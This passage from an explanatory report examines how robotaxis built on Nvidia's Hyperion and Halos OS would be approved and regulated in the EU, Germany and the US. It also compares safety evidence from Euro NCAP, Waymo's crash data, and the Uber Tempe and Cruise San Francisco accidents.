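Simulation can cover situations that are hard to stage, but it cannot replace the required physical tests. The manufacturer must compare simulated results with physical ones, keep every version of the tools that produced evidence for approval, and explain why it trusts tools from outside suppliers. Nvidia's measurements of how closely NuRec matches real drives would help, but the manufacturer would still have to show that the match is good enough for its own vehicle and ODD.

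The EU also limits how many robotaxis can be registered. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) describes the approval scheme as allowing no more than 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year across the Union. At that rate, Bolt's planned 25,000 Lucid cars would take almost 17 years to register if they were all of one type. The Commission has so far lifted the limit only for automated valet parking, which *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188* (2026) added to the list for unlimited production.

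Regulation No. 185 may offer a way past this limit, but its entry into force will not remove the limit automatically. The EU incorporates UN regulations into its own approval system either as requirements or as alternatives to EU legislation, according to the European Commission (2025). Sandhu and colleagues expect the EU to incorporate Regulation No. 185 soon.

### Permission to drive in Germany

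EU approval covers the vehicle's design, while member states keep the right to regulate how such vehicles operate in traffic. Germany does this in its Road Traffic Act, which parliament amended in 2021 to allow driverless operation. Under the act, the vehicle must be registered and have an operating permit from the Federal Motor Transport Authority. The responsible authority in the federal state must also approve the area where it will drive, so approval for streets in Munich does not extend to Hamburg, even if the same software could drive in both.

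The act also requires technical supervision by a person outside the vehicle. If a broken-down lorry blocks the lane and the robotaxi can pass only by crossing a solid line, it stops in a minimal risk condition and proposes the manoeuvre. If the supervisor approves, the robotaxi carries it out. The supervisor can also switch off the driving system, but does not steer. Under the EU rules, remote operators may likewise assist the vehicle but not drive it.

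Halos OS could supply some of the functions this arrangement requires, such as detecting faults and recording data, but not the supervisor, the maintenance schedule or the approved streets. A commercial service also needs a licence under German passenger-transport law.

### Federal rules in the United States

American manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and no authority has to approve a model before sale. These standards cover matters such as brakes, lights and crash protection, but not whether a car can drive itself. According to Sidley, there was no federal regulation specific to automated driving systems as of March 2026. A carmaker could therefore sell a Hyperion vehicle with an ordinary steering wheel and pedals even if no federal official had examined Halos OS.

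Removing the controls makes this harder, because some standards assume a human driver. The standard for car brakes, for example, requires a foot control. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can grant a manufacturer a temporary exemption, typically on evidence that the vehicle is at least as safe as one that complies. Federal law limits most such exemptions to 2,500 vehicles per manufacturer in any 12 months. NHTSA announced in September 2025 that it would adapt several standards to vehicles without manual controls. The UN forum amended about 90 regulations in June 2026, partly to accommodate such vehicles.

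U.S. federal oversight mostly begins once a vehicle is on the road, whereas a European authority can withhold approval beforehand. NHTSA can investigate a suspected defect and order a recall. The June 2025 version of its Standing General Order also requires the companies it names to report certain crashes in which an automated driving system was active within the 30 seconds before the crash. They have five days to report the most serious ones, such as those in which someone dies or the car hits a pedestrian.

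The global technical regulation does not change this by itself, because each country must go through its own process to adopt all or part of the text, as NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains. Sidley thinks the United States "almost certainly" will not copy it into federal regulations, but expects it to influence what American regulators regard as good evidence. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and replace the current mix of state rules with a clearer federal framework.

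### Permits for Los Angeles and San Francisco

Until Congress acts, the states decide who may operate a robotaxi. The service that Uber and Nvidia plan in California would need permission from two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) regulates the vehicle's use on public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulates the passenger service. The main steps, as the rules stood in 2025, were:

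| Permission | Agency | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | DMV | Road tests with a trained person ready to take over |
| Driverless testing | DMV | Road tests with nobody at the wheel |
| Deployment | DMV | Public use beyond testing |
| Driverless pilot | CPUC | Free rides without a driver |
| Driverless deployment | CPUC | Paid rides without a driver |

A paid driverless service therefore needs a deployment permit from each agency. The DMV was revising its regulations in 2025, so the conditions for a 2027 launch may differ.

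To get a DMV deployment permit, the manufacturer must define the ODD, certify that the vehicle meets federal standards or has an exemption, and certify that its own tests show the vehicle is safe. It also needs $5 million of insurance or equivalent cover. Under California law, the manufacturer is either the company that builds the car with the driving system or the one that installs the system later. Being a supplier would not by itself make Nvidia the applicant, but a company that installed the driving system in finished cars could be an applicant. The CPUC permit goes to the company providing the passenger service.

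California also holds the manufacturer responsible for traffic violations. From July 2026, a state law passed in 2024 lets police issue the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule.

### One robotaxi and four companies

Suppose a robotaxi in Munich has a division of work like the one that Uber and Autobrains plan there. Nvidia supplies Hyperion and Halos OS, Autobrains supplies the driving software, a carmaker builds the vehicle and applies for approval, and Uber runs the fleet as the registered keeper. The actual contracts may divide the work differently, but the EU and German rules imply roughly this arrangement:

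| Company | What it has to provide | Who relies on it or checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Safety manuals, component certificates, data on fault handling | The carmaker, and the approval authority through the carmaker's file |
| Autobrains | Validation results and known weaknesses of the driving model | The carmaker, and the approval authority through the carmaker's file |
| Carmaker | Safety management system, safety case, test vehicles, reports after release | The approval authority |
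| Uber | Operating area application, technical supervision, maintenance, passenger licence | German state and local authorities |

The carmaker cannot pass its responsibility for the approval to its suppliers. The March 2026 amendment to the EU rules requires the carmaker to have suitable arrangements with every organisation involved in developing, building or deploying the driving system, including service providers. Nvidia and Autobrains would therefore meet many of the requirements through their contracts with it.

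Suppose Nvidia supplies an ASIL D certificate for the exact version of Halos Core in the car. The carmaker puts it in the approval file and shows that the vehicle satisfies the assumptions in the safety manual. EU assessors, who must be competent in ISO 26262, can use the certificate as evidence about how the operating system handles faults. They still have to check how the whole car reacts when, for example, a camera fails, and whether it avoids the pedestrian on the test track. Even if the authority approves the vehicle type, Uber cannot start the service until the state authority has approved the streets and the other German permissions are in place.

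The documents also become outdated for different reasons. If Uber wants to add a district of Munich, it needs approval for the larger area, but the ISO certificate doesn't change. If Autobrains retrains its model, the certificate and the approved streets may stay the same, but the carmaker has to determine whether the vehicle approval still covers the new software.

If the robotaxi hits a person in a wheelchair, the car's recorder has to show which software version was running, and the carmaker has to report the collision to the authorities. Autobrains would examine why its model did not brake. If the carmaker used Nvidia's guardrails, Nvidia would have to help explain why the guardrails accepted the path.

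Compensation follows separate rules. Under German law the registered keeper, here Uber, is generally liable to the victim even if it did nothing wrong, and it or its insurer may try to recover the money from whoever caused the defect. A new EU product liability directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and allows claims against the maker of a defective component. A court could therefore have to decide whether the guardrails were defective, even though Nvidia had not applied for the vehicle's approval. A valid ISO certificate for Halos Core would not settle that question.

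## Evidence from crash tests, road use and past accidents

Crash tests and road use can reveal mistakes that certificates and simulations miss. Some of the most detailed outside results for a car with Nvidia's driving software come from Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, which gave the Mercedes-Benz CLA five stars in December 2025. The CLA has a human driver, however, and the most useful road evidence for robotaxis comes from other companies, including two that had serious accidents.

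### The CLA's five stars

Euro NCAP's *Mercedes-Benz CLA* (2025) gives the car 94 per cent for protecting adult occupants, 89 for child occupants, 93 for pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, and 85 for "safety assist", which covers driver assistance. Euro NCAP named it the best performer of 2025, although the Tesla Model Y and the smart #5 both scored higher for safety assist, at 92 per cent.

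Most of the points depend on how well the car protects people in a crash. Tests of braking, lane-keeping and warnings account for 39 of the 170 points available, and the CLA earned 37.3 of them:

| Test | Points |
|---|---|
| Automatic braking for pedestrians | 8.7 of 9 |
| Automatic braking for cyclists | 8.0 of 8 |
| Automatic braking for motorcyclists | 6.0 of 6 |
| Automatic braking for other cars | 7.8 of 9 |
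| Lane support, including for motorcyclists | 6.0 of 6 |
| Warning before a door opens into a cyclist's path | 0.8 of 1 |

In one of the pedestrian tests, a child runs out from behind parked vehicles, like the pedestrian behind the van in the earlier example. In others, adults cross the road by day and by night, or a car turns into a road that someone is crossing. The braking system uses a camera and radar and works at 7 km/h and above.

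These are good results for a car with a driver, but they cover only a small part of what a robotaxi would have to demonstrate. The tests stage a fixed list of dangers, and the car does not have to choose a route through a junction or drive itself to a safe place after a fault. Some of the tests also give credit for warnings that a driver then reacts to. A limited number of runs also cannot show that failures are rare. If a car passed all 100 runs of the same test, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 3 per cent on its failure rate in such encounters.

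Nvidia (2026) lists an "NCAP five-star active safety stack" among the parts of Halos OS. But Euro NCAP awards stars to whole cars, and it does not identify who wrote the CLA's braking software in its datasheet. Elsewhere, Nvidia claims only that the car's active safety features "contributed to" the rating. The same functions would need new tests in a robotaxi with different sensors and brakes.

In its announcement for the January 2026 CES show, Nvidia said it expected the CLA's point-to-point driver assistance to reach American roads by the end of the year. The announcement includes no mileage, crash count or rate at which drivers have to take over. Without the mileage, even a complete list of crashes would not be enough to calculate a crash rate.

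A low crash rate with a driver present could also understate how often the software would crash on its own, because the driver prevents some crashes. If drivers corrected 99 of every 100 dangerous mistakes by the software, the same software would crash about 100 times as often without them. The rate of necessary takeovers would be a better indicator of Level 4 safety, provided that somebody checked what would have happened without each takeover.

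### Level 4 vehicles on Hyperion

According to Potter, none of the European Hyperion projects was a full commercial service in late October 2026, and most still needed regulatory approval. Uber and Nvidia's service in Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area is due in the first half of 2027. Neither Potter's article nor Nvidia's March release describes a Hyperion robotaxi service already open to the public. Neither specifies which test vehicles have a safety driver, so it is hard to judge how close each project is to driverless operation.

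The projects also use different amounts of Nvidia's technology. The table lists the products that the announcements name for each one.

| Project | Nvidia products named | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Uber and Nvidia robotaxis | Hyperion, Nvidia's driving software, Halos OS | Launch planned for the first half of 2027 |
| Volvo Cars | Hyperion, Alpamayo Stack, Halos OS | Planned for future cars |
| Einride lorries | Hyperion, Halos, Alpamayo | Next version of Einride's software in development |
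| Bolt and Lucid robotaxis | Hyperion, Alpamayo Stack | Data collection planned for 2027 |
| Mercedes-Benz | Hyperion, Alpamayo | Extending its work to Levels 3 and 4 |
| Volkswagen ID. Buzz AD | Hyperion | Shown in Berlin in October 2026 |
| Nissan | Hyperion, with Wayve's driving software | In development |
| BYD and Geely | Hyperion | In development |
| Isuzu and TIER IV buses | Thor chip | In development |

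Only the first two entries clearly include Halos OS. Einride's "Halos" could mean the wider safety programme, since Potter mentions it together with tools for training and validation. Nvidia describes Hyperion as "supported by" Halos OS, so some of the other vehicles may also use it. But if the Isuzu bus uses only the Thor chip, its driving record would provide no evidence about Halos OS.

The same caution applies to Uber, which works with several developers. AIAIAI.FYI's *Self-driving & robotaxis*, a news digest, reported in early December 2026 that Uber and Hyundai-backed Motional had removed the safety drivers from their Las Vegas robotaxis. The item does not link that service to Nvidia.

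Uber and Nvidia aim to operate in 28 cities on four continents by 2028, which leaves little time to learn from the first cities. If the service starts in California in mid-2027 and the deadline is the end of 2028, they will have to add 26 cities in 18 months, or about three every two months. Many of those launches would happen before the California fleet had driven far enough for anyone to measure its rate of serious crashes.

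### What Waymo's crash record shows

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has published the kind of record that a Hyperion service would need. In an update on 24 September 2026, Waymo (2026) reported that its cars had 93 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had. The data cover 271.3 million miles (437 million kilometres) without a human driver, up to the end of June, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

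| Outcome of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The comparison group is everyone who drives a passenger vehicle on ordinary streets in the same areas. Waymo takes the human crash data from police records and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. It counts crashes regardless of who caused them.

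The figure for serious crashes is based on very few events. The published percentages imply about three such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. An observed count of three gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.6 to 8.8 for the expected count, so if the human figure is exact, the reduction is between 85 and 99 per cent. Chance alone is very unlikely to explain a difference that large.

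The comparison may also contain errors that the confidence intervals do not cover. Police never hear about many crashes by human drivers, so Waymo assumes that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported and raises the human rate to compensate. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82 to about 74 per cent. Waymo makes no such correction for serious crashes, which probably favours the human drivers. On the other hand, Waymo counts a serious crash only if it can obtain the police report, and marks crashes without one as unknown.

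Empty cars also lower Waymo's injury rate, regardless of how well they drive. An empty robotaxi has nobody inside to be hurt, whereas a human-driven car always has at least one person in it. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half of their miles without a passenger. This matters less for pedestrian injuries, where the difference is still large, with seven injury crashes compared with an expected 93.

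The comparison also leaves out motorways and snow, does not adjust for the time of day, and uses a human average that includes drunk drivers. The improvement varies by type of crash. Rear-end crashes, which make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, fell by only 48 per cent.

An outside study also found fewer crashes, but a smaller reduction. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, an American research institute funded by insurers, covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Researchers removed duplicates from the federal crash reports and judged which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. By that standard, Waymo had 68 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. In San Francisco the overall reduction was only 35 per cent, and in Austin Waymo's crash rate was 4 per cent higher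 than that of human drivers, though it had driven little there. Waymo's own figures for those cities are much better, but they cover more serious crashes and a longer period.

Even this record is too short to test the fatality target. At an assumed average of 15 miles an hour, Waymo's cars have driven for about 18 million hours. Testing the looser end of the target requires 30 million hours without a death.

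A new Hyperion fleet would start with no safety record. At the human rates above, it would have to drive about 0.8 million miles without an injury crash to show with 95 per cent confidence that it injures people less often than human drivers do. A fleet of 100 robotaxis, each driving 150 miles a day, would cover that distance in 53 days. Showing the same for serious injuries would take 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash, or more than two and a half years. Outsiders could check the result only if the operator published its mileage. IIHS points out that companies have to report crashes but not miles, and that only Waymo has volunteered the driverless mileage needed to calculate a rate.

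Waymo's results are evidence that a Level 4 service can be safer than average human driving in certain cities, but not about Halos OS, which has different software and sensors.

### Tempe, 2018: emergency braking switched off

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with Uber's own automated driving system and a human operator in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board, the independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published the official account, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

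| Time before impact | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 71 km/h | Radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 s | 72 km/h | Lidar detects an unknown object, which the software treats as stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 s | 72 km/h | The classification switches repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 s | 72 km/h | The software classifies her as a bicycle |
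| 1.5 s | 70 km/h | She is partly in the car's lane, and the software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 s | 70 km/h | Steering around her is no longer possible, and a one-second delay in braking begins |
| 0.2 s | 65 km/h | The delay ends, an alarm sounds and the software plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 s | 63 km/h | The operator turns the steering wheel |

Radar first detected the woman when she was about 107 metres away, and the car could have stopped in 49 metres with moderate braking at 4 m/s². But each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of her earlier positions. It therefore kept treating her as a new object and never determined that she was walking across the road. The design also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

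Uber had added the one-second delay to keep false alarms from causing needless hard braking, and it relied on the operator to act in a real emergency. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent the crash when the delay ended, the software did not brake hard to make the crash less severe. Ignoring the time the brakes need to respond, braking at Uber's limit of 7 m/s² from 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced the speed at impact from 63 to about 28 km/h. It might also have given the woman time to walk clear.

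Volvo's emergency braking could have done better, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might have interfered with each other, and because the brake controller had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so these results are probably optimistic.

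The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she had looked down for most of the last six seconds. The NTSB also criticised Uber's weak safety culture and found that switching off Volvo's emergency braking had removed "a layer of safety redundancy". After the crash, Uber made Volvo's braking available during automated driving, which shows that the conflict between the two systems could be resolved.

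Halos OS addresses the missing layer with emergency braking and the rule-based stack. But if a carmaker also fits its own emergency braking system, the car again needs a rule for which command the brakes follow. Nvidia's vehicle abstraction layer puts commands into a standard form, but Nvidia has not published which command takes priority.

The other two failures could recur in a rule-based stack. Uber's software already had separate modules for detection, prediction and planning, so an explicit list of objects did not prevent the mistake. Nvidia's guardrails would help only if they kept an object's history when its classification changed, or reacted to a moving obstacle without first classifying it. Nvidia must also choose how long to wait to confirm a danger, the same choice that led Uber to add its delay. At 70 km/h, a car travels 19 metres in one second, and Nvidia has not published how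 long its checks wait. The monitors in Halos Core would probably not have helped, because Uber's system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip.

### San Francisco, 2023: a pull-over that dragged a pedestrian

The second accident involved a robotaxi with nobody inside. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then drove on with her trapped underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

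NHTSA investigated how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians after receiving two reports of crashes involving pedestrians. Much of the technical detail comes from a report by the engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise hired along with the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Smith (2024) notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients include Cruise and General Motors, so the account was not fully independent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines from the two firms' reports. Times in the table count from the robotaxi's first contact with the woman.

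| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| −7.9 s | The woman enters the crosswalk against the signal, and the robotaxi keeps accelerating |
| −4.7 s | She stops in the next lane because oncoming traffic blocks her way |
| −2.9 s | A Nissan in that lane hits her at 35 km/h |
| −0.78 s | She enters the robotaxi's lane, 6.6 metres ahead of it |
| −0.25 s | The robotaxi sends steering and braking commands |
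| 0 s | It hits her at 30 km/h, and its software registers a side impact |
| 0.23 s | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over, dragging her at up to 12 km/h |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect to the car, which is already moving |
| 5.8 s | Wheel slip makes the software start to slow the car |
| 8.8 s | The car stops for good, after dragging her about 6 metres |

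According to Exponent, the robotaxi would have avoided the first collision, even after the Nissan hit the woman, if it had begun to brake when she entered its lane. It sent the braking command half a second later, and hard braking began only after the impact. Almost five seconds before the impact, the robotaxi's predictions for the Nissan and the woman were consistent with a collision between them, but its software did not account for that possibility.

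The car did further harm when it moved again. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors that Exponent found: the software was wrong about where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her, and where the car was. The software registered a side impact and tried to reach a minimal risk condition by pulling out of traffic. The left side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software did not track them. The car stopped early because her body made a wheel slip. Otherwise, it might have dragged her up to 30 metres.

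According to NHTSA, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles in November 2023 because the collision detection system could make a car pull over when it should have remained stationary. Exponent found no hardware or software failure, so this accident also falls under SOTIF rather than functional safety.

Emergency braking in Halos OS could have prevented the contact if it had reacted as soon as the woman entered the lane, but Nvidia has not published how quickly it reacts. The published steps of the Safety Force Field would not by themselves have given an earlier warning. They compare the car's own claimed set with those of other road users, but the danger began with an overlap between the claimed sets of two other road users, the Nissan and the pedestrian.

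A robotaxi whose computer has failed on a motorway should try to reach the hard shoulder, but one that has hit a person should normally stay where it is. If the fallback planner receives the wrong diagnosis after an impact, it may carry out the wrong manoeuvre exactly as designed. The guardrails could also approve that manoeuvre, because a person under the car may be missing from the object list and the road ahead looks clear. Hyperion has more sensors than are needed to check the path on an open road, but Nvidia's sensor list does not specify whether any of them covers the space under the car.

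Koopman argues that the car should have needed permission from remote staff before it moved again, because it had recently tracked a pedestrian who had then disappeared. A rule-based system could apply a simple rule of this kind. After any impact, if a pedestrian had been nearby in the previous few seconds, the car would stay still until a person had checked the cameras. Cruise's staff connected within five seconds, so even a short wait might have prevented the dragging. The drawback is that cars would sometimes block lanes after harmless bumps.

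Nvidia's public list of safety functions includes no rule for what the car does after a collision. The data recorder in Halos SDK would help investigators reconstruct such an accident. Nvidia, the carmaker or the operator may determine whether the software remembers a person who disappears from view close to the car, what makes the car stay still, and who can allow it to move again.
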